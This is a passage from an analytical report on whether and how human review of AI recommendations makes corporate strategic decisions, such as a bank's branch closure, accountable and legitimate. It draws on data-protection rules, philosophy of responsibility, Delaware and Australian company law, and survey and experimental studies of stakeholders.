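Surveys of businesses should therefore be read with caution. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft guidance's likely effects, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. It also cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and attributes the low figure to many systems keeping some human involvement. The recruitment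 findings suggest another explanation, that businesses count a click as involvement.

### Why most strategic decisions fall outside these rules

The British and Californian rules, like the EU rule in the SCHUFA case, protect people whose personal data an organisation uses to make a decision about them. A ranking of two branches by profit and local need is not a decision about any particular person, even if 40 people lose their jobs because of it. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, promotion and dismissal, but not choosing a site or a market.

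In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million because automated systems had deactivated drivers' accounts without adequate human review (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal. The European Data Protection Board's notice of the fine, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cites the EU's restriction on automated decisions about individuals. That restriction would not normally apply if a ride-hailing company used an AI system to decide to leave a whole city, even though every driver there would lose the work at once.

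The rules can cover one part of a strategic decision but not another. They would not cover the bank's choice to close branch A, but they probably would cover its use of a score to decide which of the branch's employees to keep. The law may therefore require more human attention to the choice among the 40 employees than to the closure that put all their jobs at risk.

One reason for drawing the line here is that data protection law gives individuals rights over their own data. Another is that people affected by closures have other protections in many countries, such as consultation with unions. Directors also have their own duties, which the next section covers. But a company that wants to examine its strategic decisions properly can't assume that complying with these rules is enough.

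Companies can still adopt the conditions voluntarily, and some are easier to meet in strategy. A board that closes two branches a year can spend days on each, while a recruiter with 10,000 applications can't spend even five minutes on each. The rule that design work doesn't count as human involvement also needs adjusting. The person who configures a hiring tool knows nothing about next year's applicants, but a board that chooses the weight on profit for one closure may know which two towns it affects and at what weight the result changes. If the board debates the weight knowing this, it has arguably made the most important part of the decision before the software calculates anything.

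### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have asked a related question about machines that act with little supervision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control, mainly with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. The conditions apply to the whole system of people, machines and procedures rather than to the person at the end of it.

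The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. Suppose the last cash machine near branch A shuts down a week before the vote. The bank's directors care about access to cash, so the shutdown is a reason to reconsider closing the branch. The process tracks that reason if the decision would change in response. Tracking fails if the closure would go ahead because the data are three months old and nobody can update them, however long the directors debate.

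The second condition, tracing, requires that people can trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. This excludes a common arrangement in which the board accepts responsibility for the closure without understanding how the model works, and the data scientist who does understand it regards the closure as the board's business.

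Tracking and tracing help with strategic decisions because many people contribute to each one, whereas the legal tests mostly concern one reviewer and one decision. Tracking allows the bank to build in its values early, for example by setting a minimum level of access to cash that no score can outweigh. Tracing prevents the bank from dividing the work so finely that nobody understands the whole.

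The two approaches can conflict. A well-designed system might track the right reasons without anyone reviewing its individual outputs. It would then meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition but fail the ICO's test. The ICO's stricter rule makes sense where designers can't foresee every case, but the people it requires to review outputs may make those outputs worse.

Tracking is also harder to check than it looks, because it concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. The bank can partly test this by rerunning the software with different inputs, but it can't do the same with its board. Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. A process that responds perfectly to the directors' reasons may ignore the town's, like the bankers and recruiters who put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. A company can therefore fully control a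 decision that is not rightful by any moral standard that gives weight to the town.

### What managers report

Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis, in *Dancing with the algorithm*, studied how senior managers keep control of decisions made with AI. They invited 1,256 top managers at large Italian companies to take part, and 122 did. They then discussed the findings with two groups of five, one of academics and one of senior managers.

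They divide a decision into four phases. Managers frame the problem, evaluate the options, commit to one of them and enact it. What managers learn when they enact a decision then affects which data they collect for the next one. Human involvement can fail differently in each phase:

- When managers frame the problem, AI may already have determined what seems relevant. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis suggest workshops in which people agree on the objectives before they consult any AI system.
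- When they evaluate options, the system may emphasise whatever is easy to count and leave out caveats. A second team could interpret the same output independently and report what is missing.
- When they commit, they may adopt the system's reasons as their own. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis want them to record both why they expect the choice to work and what it is for.
- When they enact the decision, AI may carry out more and more of it. Companies could list the decisions that always need a person's approval.

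The common idea is "epistemic friction", the study's term for structured challenge to AI outputs. Managers might have to write down competing interpretations, or disagree in an organised way before the final choice. Some managers said disagreement with the AI was useful because it made them think harder. The evidence on such techniques in the previous section is mixed, and this study didn't test whether they improve decisions.

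The four phases are useful because the legal tests focus on the moment of commitment. A board may examine the final recommendation thoroughly but have had no part in framing the problem. In the bank's case, that framing ruled out shorter hours at both branches.

The study is weaker as evidence of what managers do. The managers answered ten open-ended questions alone and e-mailed their answers, so nobody could ask on the spot for an example or a document, although Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis call these in-depth interviews. One manager wrote, "We've kept key decisions human-led. AI advises, we decide." The employers in the UK investigation said much the same about recruitment, but the regulator's evidence suggested otherwise. Few managers would tell a researcher that they approve whatever the system recommends, and some may not realise that they do.

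Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis acknowledge that they relied on people's own accounts of the past and studied only large companies in one country. They compared managers who replied with those who didn't and found no sign of bias, but this kind of comparison can't show whether the managers who question AI least were also the least interested in answering questions about it. Researchers can learn from interviews which practices managers know about and how they justify them. To find out how often managers follow these practices, researchers would have to watch real decisions or read the records. To find out whether the practices help, they would also have to compare decisions made with and without them.

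Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis also warn of "symbolic autonomy", in which managers keep the right to decide in principle but the process leaves them little real choice. One manager they quote said the company tells the story of how it used AI because this is "part of the decision's credibility". Stakeholders need some way to check that story.

### Records that an outsider could check

The draft UK guidance tells organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved in a decision, but a form with a box marked "reviewed by a human" would prove very little. A useful record contains things that would be missing, or different, if nobody had examined the recommendation. For the closure of branch A, it could include:

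- the papers each director received, with the date, and the dates on which the bank gave notice on the lease and told investors
- each director's view before seeing the AI's recommendation
- the questions directors asked, who answered them, and what changed as a result
- who chose the weight on profit, and at what weight the other branch would close
- the options the bank dropped before the vote, and why
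- reasons for the decision that refer to facts about these two branches.

The dates show whether directors had time and whether they acted before the bank was committed. The questions are evidence of competence and actual use. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis describe a similar tool, the "why-not log", in which managers document how they reframed or resisted the AI's suggestions. The log should also cover agreement, since a director who accepts the recommendation after checking the visitor numbers has as much to record as one who rejects it.

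Companies can fake most evidence of human involvement. A language model can write two pages of plausible objections and answers in seconds, even after the vote. Automatic logs of when somebody opened a file are harder to fake, though they don't prove that anybody read it. An auditor could also ask a director to explain, without notes, what would have changed the decision. For routine decisions, a company can insert a few recommendations with known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Doing this with a real closure decision would be reckless, but a board could practise on an invented one.

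Publishing a general description of the process is not enough. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, focusing on a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The register describes the data, the complaints procedure and the caseworkers' discretion over the final decision. Eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices helped map how the system works. The mapping exposed risks that the register alone would not have shown, including people being unable to contest wrongful decisions. de Troya and colleagues also cite proposals to design registers for intermediaries such as oversight authorities and watchdogs, who can interpret them better than most citizens can. This approach could also suit strategic decisions, because a company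 that refuses to publish its plans might still show the records to an auditor or a union adviser in confidence.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, is the easiest figure to collect. A rate of zero over thousands of decisions is a good reason to investigate. In 2019 the regulator advised flagging reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential, since a reviewer may agree simply because the system was right.

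Boards make too few strategic decisions for their override rate to mean much. Suppose an AI system's recommendations are wrong one time in ten, and a perfect board rejects exactly the wrong ones. Over five decisions, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that this board overrides nothing and so has the same record as a board that approves everything without reading the papers.

A higher override rate can be just as misleading. Suppose software marks 200 of 1,000 job applications green and 800 red. A recruiter reads the green ones, turns down 40 of them, and rejects all the red ones unread. The override rate is 4%, which looks like evidence of independent judgement, but 80% of applicants had no real review. If the company sets a target for overrides, managers can meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

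The override rate also misses questioning that happens before the final recommendation. A director might notice the shorter opening hours and have the analyst correct the visitor numbers, after which the software might recommend keeping branch A open. If the board accepts that advice, the statistics record no override.

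## Who must answer for the decision

Suppose the bank closes branch A, and a customer who cannot drive asks a director why. If the director replies that the software gave A the lower score, the customer learns how the bank chose but not what justifies the choice. A person is answerable for a decision if others can ask that person for the reasons behind it and the person has a duty to give them. The moral case for questioning AI recommendations is that managers who don't question them cannot fulfil this duty:

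1. Decision-makers owe a justification to the people they affect.
2. A justification must state the reasons on which they actually made the decision.
3. Managers who accepted an AI recommendation without examining it have no such reasons to give.
4. These managers therefore cannot give the justification they owe.

To conclude from this that the decision lacks normative legitimacy, one must also assume that a decision is rightful only if somebody can give the people affected the justification they deserve. Someone who rejects this assumption could say that the director owes the customer an apology but the bank was still right to close the branch.

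### Whether companies owe people a justification

Philosophers have mostly defended the first premise for governments. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that a legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. For example, taxpayers must be able to scrutinise the factors that software uses to pick out the most likely tax evaders, not just be told that it does so. Unlike a tax authority, however, a bank cannot force anyone to do anything by closing a branch.

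Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a reason to extend the duty to explain decisions to companies. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return, and thinks that such power always needs justifying, whoever holds it. On this view, a customer who changes banks owes nobody an explanation, because one customer has hardly any power over a bank, but a bank that closes the last branch in a town does owe one, because it has considerable power over the town.

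However, Lazar's strictest standards apply when the stakes are high and the powerful use their power to govern, as social media companies do when they police speech. A bank that closes a branch is probably not governing the town. Lazar also thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community that authorises them, and no electorate authorises a bank's closures.

A different account fits companies better. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2025) argue that decision-makers owe epistemic and practical duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. For a closure, the epistemic duty might require the bank to find out what would happen to A's customers, and the practical duty might require it to weigh what it found. A bank that never investigated would then wrong its customers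 even if none of them asked for an explanation. The bank couldn't consider thousands of customers individually, as it could a loan applicant, but it could consider groups of them, such as those who do not bank online.

Reasons can also be valuable when nobody can appeal, as is usual after a closure. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) points out that supreme courts publish reasons even though their decisions are final, and that this gives the public something specific to criticise.

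The first premise is therefore plausible when a decision seriously harms people who depend on the company, but much less plausible for other strategic decisions. For example, a company that enters a new market and takes customers from a rival does not seem to owe the rival an explanation.

### Good results without reasons

Some philosophers hold that a procedure is legitimate because of its results. Danaher sets out one such argument, which the philosopher David Estlund constructed in order to reject. Its premises are that some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and that some people are better at recognising the better ones. Its conclusion is that decisions would be more legitimate if those people made them. If an AI system recognises good outcomes better than any person, the same reasoning supports deferring to it.

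Averaging in the best investor's ranking made Gemini's forecasts for Kickstarter projects less accurate. If a manager's scrutiny has the same effect on a decision about a closure, the staff get a worse decision so that the manager can give reasons for it. An employee could reasonably prefer an unexplained decision that keeps the company in business to a well-explained one that ruins it. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also doubts that people have a right to explanations of automated decisions, because the explanations they want are difficult or impossible to extract from the systems. Taylor prefers to judge such systems by their outcomes.

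Danaher replies by favouring a mixed view, in which both results and procedure matter and better results can make up for some loss of understanding. If only results mattered, mistreating witnesses would be legitimate whenever it made verdicts more accurate, and if only procedure mattered, so would a respectful process that clearly led to disaster.

In strategy, people also disagree about how much weight profit should have, so a bank that says the closure produced good results has already taken a side. Good results may therefore excuse a manager for being unable to explain a forecast, but not for being unable to explain the bank's priorities.

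### Reasons invented afterwards

Suppose the bank closes branch A because it gets few visits and then discovers that the roof is unsafe. The unsafe roof was a good reason to close the branch, but it wasn't the bank's reason. According to the second premise, the bank cannot justify its decision by pointing to the roof.

There are practical grounds for insisting that a company give its real reasons for a decision. If a bank says it closed a branch because of the roof, but actually closed it over visitor numbers, a customer who proves that the roof is sound achieves nothing. And a company that may choose its reasons afterwards will choose the most attractive ones. Rubel, Castro and Pham set a different standard in *What we informationally owe each other*. They hold that an algorithmic system is justifiable if the people subject to it can reasonably endorse it, and a reason that nobody thought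 of at the time might meet that standard.

A stronger objection is that people often don't know their own reasons. In an experiment published in 2005 by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. If human explanations are this unreliable, it seems unfair to condemn managers who follow AI for lacking real reasons. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, similarly worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard.

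The objection refutes a strict version of the premise, on which a justification must report the true psychological cause of a decision. It does not refute a weaker version, which requires reasons that the decision-makers accepted at the time and that would have changed the decision if they had turned out to be false. Lazar similarly argues that institutions can explain their decisions without anybody probing the private motives of the people in them. A board might record before a vote that it will keep branch A open if most of that branch's customers live more than ten miles from the next one. This counts as such a reason, whatever the directors privately felt. A manager who would have approved any recommendation has no such reason.

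### Relying on experts

The manager in the third premise does seem to have one reason, namely that the system is usually right. People often rely on experts in this way. A director who reads an engineer's report that a roof is unsafe has good reason to close the building, even if the director cannot repeat the calculations. Danaher concedes that public decision-making already involves deference to experts, because nobody can understand the grounds for every decision.

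Philosophers of science disagree about whether opaque AI deserves similar trust. Koskinen argues that nobody can have rational grounds to trust results that depend on it, partly because an AI application is not an appropriate thing to trust. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that trust in AI-based science does not require full transparency.

For company decisions, what the manager knows about the system matters more. A board can check an engineer's qualifications and past work, and ask about anything odd in the report. If an AI system has accurately forecast customer losses for 50 earlier closures, that record can give the board some of the same grounds for trust. But a manager who has never looked at the record can't cite it as a reason, and for a first entry into a new country there may be no record. Even a good forecasting record can't justify the weight given to profit,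 which is a value judgement.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that people often overstate how opaque algorithms are, because a company can usually disclose its training data's characteristics and its main design choices. They also argue that decision-makers can use secrecy to hide self-serving choices. The disputed weight in the bank's case is a single number, so the bank would not be excused by claiming that nobody could have explained the software.

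### Answering as a company

Perhaps no individual needs to have all the reasons. No single engineer can explain every part of an airliner, but the manufacturer can answer questions about any of them. Similarly, an analyst could explain the forecast of customer losses, a finance director the savings, and the board how it weighed the two. Some of the duty to answer would then fall on people who never vote on the decision. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) observes that decision-support tools move part of the responsibility from the decision-maker to the analyst.

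This is probably the best reply to the third premise, because it describes how large organisations actually work. The difficulty is that the separate answers may not add up to a justification. Suppose three directors agree that the bank should close branch A only if this saves enough money and A's customers can manage without it:

| | Saves enough? | Customers can manage? | Close A? |
|---|---|---|---|
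| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of directors accepts each reason for closing the branch, but a majority also opposes closing it. If the board votes on the reasons and lets software draw the conclusion, the branch closes against the judgement of two out of three directors. The bank could state its reasons, but only one director would believe they justified the closure.

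*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees about group decisions of this kind. A procedure can leave no individual responsible for some outcomes, or it can fragment responsibility by making different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome. A procedure that avoids both problems must let one person determine the decision. Companies can't avoid this constraint by designing a better voting procedure, but they can give someone the duty to collect the reasons, check that they fit together and present them, which would make that person answerable without having decided alone.

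After these replies, the argument supports a weaker claim than the common one. A board that debated and set the weight itself, and had good grounds to trust the forecast of customer losses, could justify closing branch A without questioning the software's final recommendation. A board that did neither could not justify the closure unless someone else in the company had done this work with the board's authority. Even when a justification exists, the customer who asked the question gets it only if the bank shares it. Danaher similarly criticises human review because it may leave the public dependent on a small group of experts instead of on the algorithm.

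### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Having to answer for a decision is different from deserving blame for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats blame as appropriate only when the answer fails. A director who checked the visitor numbers but was misled by a falsified report must still explain the closure, but has a good excuse. One who read nothing must explain it too, but has no justification or excuse.

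The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines can leave nobody to blame. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products. But a machine that learns may behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee or control, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible. Society must then either ban such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which no one is responsible for what the machines do. Philosophers still disagree about this gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who think nothing can close it, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it.

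Some people who build AI share the fatalists' worry. In *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with AI practitioners, an engineering manager says "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". An engineer says it is hard to hold any one person accountable because the systems are probabilistic. The engineer's reason isn't convincing for strategy, because insurers also work with probabilities and still have to answer for the prices they set.

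Matthias's argument doesn't apply directly to AI-supported decisions, because people formally make them. The bank's board may be unable to predict what the software will recommend, but it knows the recommendation before it votes and can reject it. Any responsibility gap is more likely to come from the number of people involved. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) examines group decisions in which no individual is responsible, in the sense that none could have prevented the outcome. Suppose five directors vote unanimously to close branch A. Each could truthfully say that voting against would have changed nothing, because the motion would still have passed by four votes to one. This could happen before AI, but an AI system adds contributors, such as the supplier and the analyst who wrote the prompt, who can each say that the board decided.

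According to a 1979 IBM training manual quoted in Bonderud's *AI decision-making* (2025), a computer should never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Requiring one person to sign off on the decision makes someone accountable, but that person can be blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

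Suppose head office requires a regional manager to approve each branch closure, but provides only the final scores and expects an answer the same day. If closing branch A turns out badly, head office can point to the manager's signature. The manager did approve the closure, but lacked the information, time and authority to do anything else. The executives who designed the process had all three, so they should answer for the decision. A company therefore can't make a decision legitimate just by having a manager sign it, and a manager who receives such a request has good reason to refuse or to record what was missing. A later section discusses whom the public would actually blame.

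Many companies have not settled who should answer. In a survey of 775 leaders in several countries by the Conference Board, a business research organisation, 37% said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*). Where AI was highly integrated, 85% reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% where the organisation was still exploring AI. Companies may sort out ownership as they use AI more, or those with clear ownership may find it easier to adopt AI. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right. "AI-related leadership decisions" could also include decisions about which AI to buy, not just decisions made with its help.

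Only 5% of the same leaders thought a traditional model centred on one leader best suited the AI era, while 90% chose a hybrid, distributed or shared model. These models may have advantages, but they spread responsibility further, which makes it harder for an outsider to find the person who knows why a decision was made.

A smaller survey by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer suggests that boards and executives see responsibility for AI differently. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, reports that 53% of board members but only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI. In Pearl Meyer's *Boards say the C-suite owns the AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*, 90% of boards placed the responsibility with top executives, who did not agree among themselves about which of them had it. The survey had just over 100 respondents, so the exact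 percentages mean little, but this kind of disagreement can leave a question about a closure unanswered.

### What company law requires of directors

Directors have a legal duty to inform themselves before they decide, but they owe it to the company and its shareholders, not to the town. Delaware, where about two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, has the most influential rules. Directors there must consider all material information reasonably available to them, as Mojica (2026) explains in *AI In The C-Suite*. In the leading case, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court held that directors had breached this duty by agreeing to sell their company after a two-hour meeting without a valuation study.

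Delaware courts generally avoid judging whether a business decision was wise. Under the business judgement rule, they presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interests, and anyone who sues has to overcome that presumption. The rule gives boards freedom to take risks, since a court will not hold directors liable merely because a merger failed or a closure lost more customers than the AI had forecast.

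Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute, directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers reliance on anyone else the company selected with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within that person's expertise. A board that relies on an investment bank's valuation can therefore usually defend itself even if the valuation was wrong.

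An AI system probably does not qualify as an expert under this section, because it is not a person. Mojica adds that it has no professional credentials and cannot give sworn assurances or be sanctioned for misconduct. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, concludes that a board has to rely on the people who use and validate the AI rather than on the AI itself. If an analyst checks an AI forecast and presents it as the analyst's own work, the directors can rely on the analyst. It is an open question whether they are still protected if the analyst only passed the forecast on, and the chain of summaries in Hill's example shows how easily that could happen.

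Losing this protection does not in itself make directors liable. The business judgement rule would still apply, so the person suing would have to show that the directors had failed to inform themselves. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Directors who blindly followed an AI recommendation might therefore breach their duty without having to pay damages.

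Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks, a duty named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that directors who use AI for this monitoring don't need to understand how the models work internally, but must try to validate and supervise them. It also states that the law protects reliance on competent experts only when that reliance is informed. The standard is still lenient. Mojica thinks a board could escape liability even if its monitoring system caught only 40% of illegal payments, because the board did have a system.

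No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Recent rulings on other risks favour directors. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, dismissed claims that Boeing's directors had failed in their oversight before a door plug blew out of one of its aircraft in flight in 2024. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), the ruling confirms that liability depends on bad faith. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that a decision that looks bad in hindsight is not by itself evidence of bad faith.

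Australian law is closer to the common claim. Section 189 of the Corporations Act 2001 presumes that a director's reliance on employees, professional advisers or other experts was reasonable, but only if the director relied in good faith and had independently assessed the information or advice. In 2011 the Federal Court found that directors of the property group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that classified more than A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on managers and auditors, but the court held that they should have read and understood the accounts themselves. A director who relied on an AI-drafted paper without assessing it would find it hard to use this section, even if a competent employee had presented the paper.

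Neither system gives the customer of branch A an answer. A board can meet its legal duties by carefully studying how the closure would affect shareholders. It could also breach them while treating the town well, for instance by keeping the branch open without checking the cost.

### A takeover plan from a chatbot

*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, a March 2026 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, shows how a court can deal with an executive who used AI to plan a major decision. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. It also agreed that the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, would keep operational control, and that it could dismiss them only for cause.

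When internal forecasts showed that a new game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger the extra payment, Krafton's chief executive asked a chatbot to help devise a "takeover" strategy. Krafton then locked the studio out of its own publishing platform and dismissed all three leaders, saying the game was not ready. After the sellers' representative sued, Krafton dropped that reason and said instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of company data.

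The court found that these new justifications were pretexts. It reinstated Gill with full authority over the studio and extended the period in which the sellers could earn the extra payment. It left any damages for a later stage.

This was a contract dispute, so it doesn't settle what directors must do when they rely on AI. Krafton's chief executive knew what he wanted and used the chatbot to get it, so the case isn't an example of blind reliance either. But the court insisted on real reasons, as the second premise requires, and held the company to its promises even though a chatbot had helped with the plan. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' prompts may become evidence, because legal privilege may not cover them if no lawyer was giving advice. If a director asks a chatbot to find respectable grounds for closing branch A, the prompts may therefore record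 the decision more accurately than the board's minutes do.

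## How stakeholders judge decisions made with AI

The customers of branch A may reject the closure however good the bank's reasons are, or accept it without hearing any. If the common claim is right, people will think better of a decision when a manager has questioned the AI. Most experiments test this indirectly, by telling participants that a person oversaw or took part in the decision and checking whether they judge it differently. Sometimes they do, but the decision's outcome, its inputs and the chance to appeal have often mattered more.

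### Results, inputs and safeguards

The most detailed evidence about companies comes from Martin and Waldman, who ran nine surveys of 384 to 538 Americans each. Respondents read 20 to 30 short descriptions, or vignettes, of a company's decision about which adverts a person sees online, which songs a playlist suggests, which videos a platform takes down, which applicants a firm hires or which insurance claims it pays. In eight of the surveys, a computer program made the decision. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that "This decision is legitimate" on a slider that ran from −100 to +100 but showed no numbers. Depending on the survey, the vignettes also described the result for the person concerned, an unusual input or a safeguard.

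People were more tolerant of programs that made trivial decisions. When the vignette described only the decision, they rated programs for hiring and insurance 47 points lower than programs for adverts and music. In the survey that also described the result, a bad result, such as a rejected job application, lowered ratings by 44 points. Ratings fell more for trivial decisions (from 50 to −9) than for important ones (from 23 to −3), perhaps because people expect a computer to get easy things right.

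The inputs a program used mattered even more. Favourable decisions averaged 33.23, but −34.18 if the program had partly relied on the person's race. This was well below the average of −4.07 for unfavourable decisions that did not use race. Programs that used the day of the week, which is arbitrary but not discriminatory, scored between 23 and 35 points lower than those that used people's online activity.

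Four of the surveys included safeguards. The table shows how many points each safeguard added or took away, compared with only telling people that a program had made the decision.

| What else the vignette described | Right to appeal | Outside audit | Hired overseer | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4.5 | −3.0 | −6.5 | −6.6 |
| Result | +8.3 | +3.0 | −0.4 | −4.6 |
| Inputs | +1.1 | +1.4 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
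| Result and inputs | +1.7 | +2.2 | +0.3 | −2.0 |

The right to appeal to a review board helped most. Decisions with a bad result averaged −4.07 in the survey without safeguards and 17.89 in a later survey when people could appeal. The right to appeal may explain only part of that 22-point difference, because the two figures come from different respondents. Within the later survey, it added about 8 points over a notice, averaged across good and bad results. It made little difference to decisions with a good result, which people have little reason to appeal. The benefit also nearly vanished in the surveys where some decisions relied on race or the day of the week. Even when people could appeal, decisions that used race and had a good result averaged −24.59.

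The hired overseer never did significantly better than a notice, and in one survey did significantly worse. This seems to count against the common claim, but respondents read only that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the automated decision. They did not learn whether that professional examined anything, and some may have thought the appointment was only for show. The surveys therefore show that announcing oversight does little for legitimacy, but not how people would react to a reviewer who had visibly found and corrected a mistake.

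In the remaining survey, people made the decisions without a program. Ratings averaged −17.11, compared with −20.65 in a survey that gave the same kinds of detail about decisions by a program. Martin and Waldman report no test of this small difference. The same faults also lowered ratings by similar amounts. Relying on race lowered them by 40 points when a person decided and 42 when a program did, and a bad result lowered them by 13 and 15 points respectively. Respondents apparently objected to bad reasons and bad results whether a person or a program was responsible.

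For the bank, this suggests that directors who question the software's ranking can increase legitimacy by changing the decision. If a director discovers that the software ranks branches partly by their customers' ethnicity and has that input removed, the closure no longer depends on something most people would condemn. Telling the town that directors "reviewed" the ranking would probably increase legitimacy much less. But people can only object to inputs they know about, and a bank's customers seldom see its formula, whereas the vignettes stated the inputs.

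### Advice from a banker and an AI

A human overseer may matter more to people who have to act on the AI's output themselves. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large German savings bank that tested whether customers are more likely to follow AI investment advice when a banker helped produce it.

Researchers trained an AI model to predict which personal loans borrowers would fail to repay. Then 27 bankers assessed ten loans each, saw the AI's risk ratings and made final recommendations. Of these recommendations, 30% differed from the AI's. Overall, the bankers' recommendations were about as accurate as the AI's.

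Next, 130 customers received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it. They then received advice and decided again, knowing that a lottery would select some of their decisions for real payment. Yang and colleagues randomly divided them into three groups. One received the AI's advice, another received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, and the third received the same advice as the second but was not told about the AI.

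Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans, and smaller and not statistically significant for safer ones. On the four loans where the two sources gave identical advice, customers followed the banker and AI 79% of the time and the AI alone 68% of the time. Most of the advice was good, so customers whose advice involved a banker earned about 45% more.

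Yang and colleagues tested whether customers followed advice from a banker and an AI together more often because they expected it to be better. In an online experiment, they told 87 people that the advice was right about 70% of the time whether or not a banker was involved. Participants still followed it about 7 percentage points more often when one was. Their expectations of bankers were not especially high, since beforehand they had expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time. Differences in how accurate they expected each adviser to be did not explain the effect either.

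Emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, seemed to explain the effect. A banker's involvement increased it mainly among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, and participants with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the experiment varied the adviser but only measured emotional trust, with a short questionnaire at the end. The researchers found no significant sign that participants wanted someone to share responsibility for the decision.

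Following advice is also different from regarding a decision as legitimate. The customers could ignore the banker and stood to gain if the advice was right, whereas a customer of branch A can't decline the closure and may gain nothing from it.

### How much the person does

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) comes closer to the common claim because participants were told how the reviewer worked. The 1,598 American participants read about officials who decide where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7, without learning what the officials had decided.

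| Who analyses the case | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official, without a computer | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A computer, and always an official as well | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A computer, and only sometimes an official as well | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| A computer, which also decides | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The official had the final say in the second and third procedures, but in the third usually relied on the computer's analysis alone, which made human involvement nominal in most cases. Participants rated the third procedure significantly less fair than the one in which an official analysed every case, but significantly fairer than leaving the decision to the computer.

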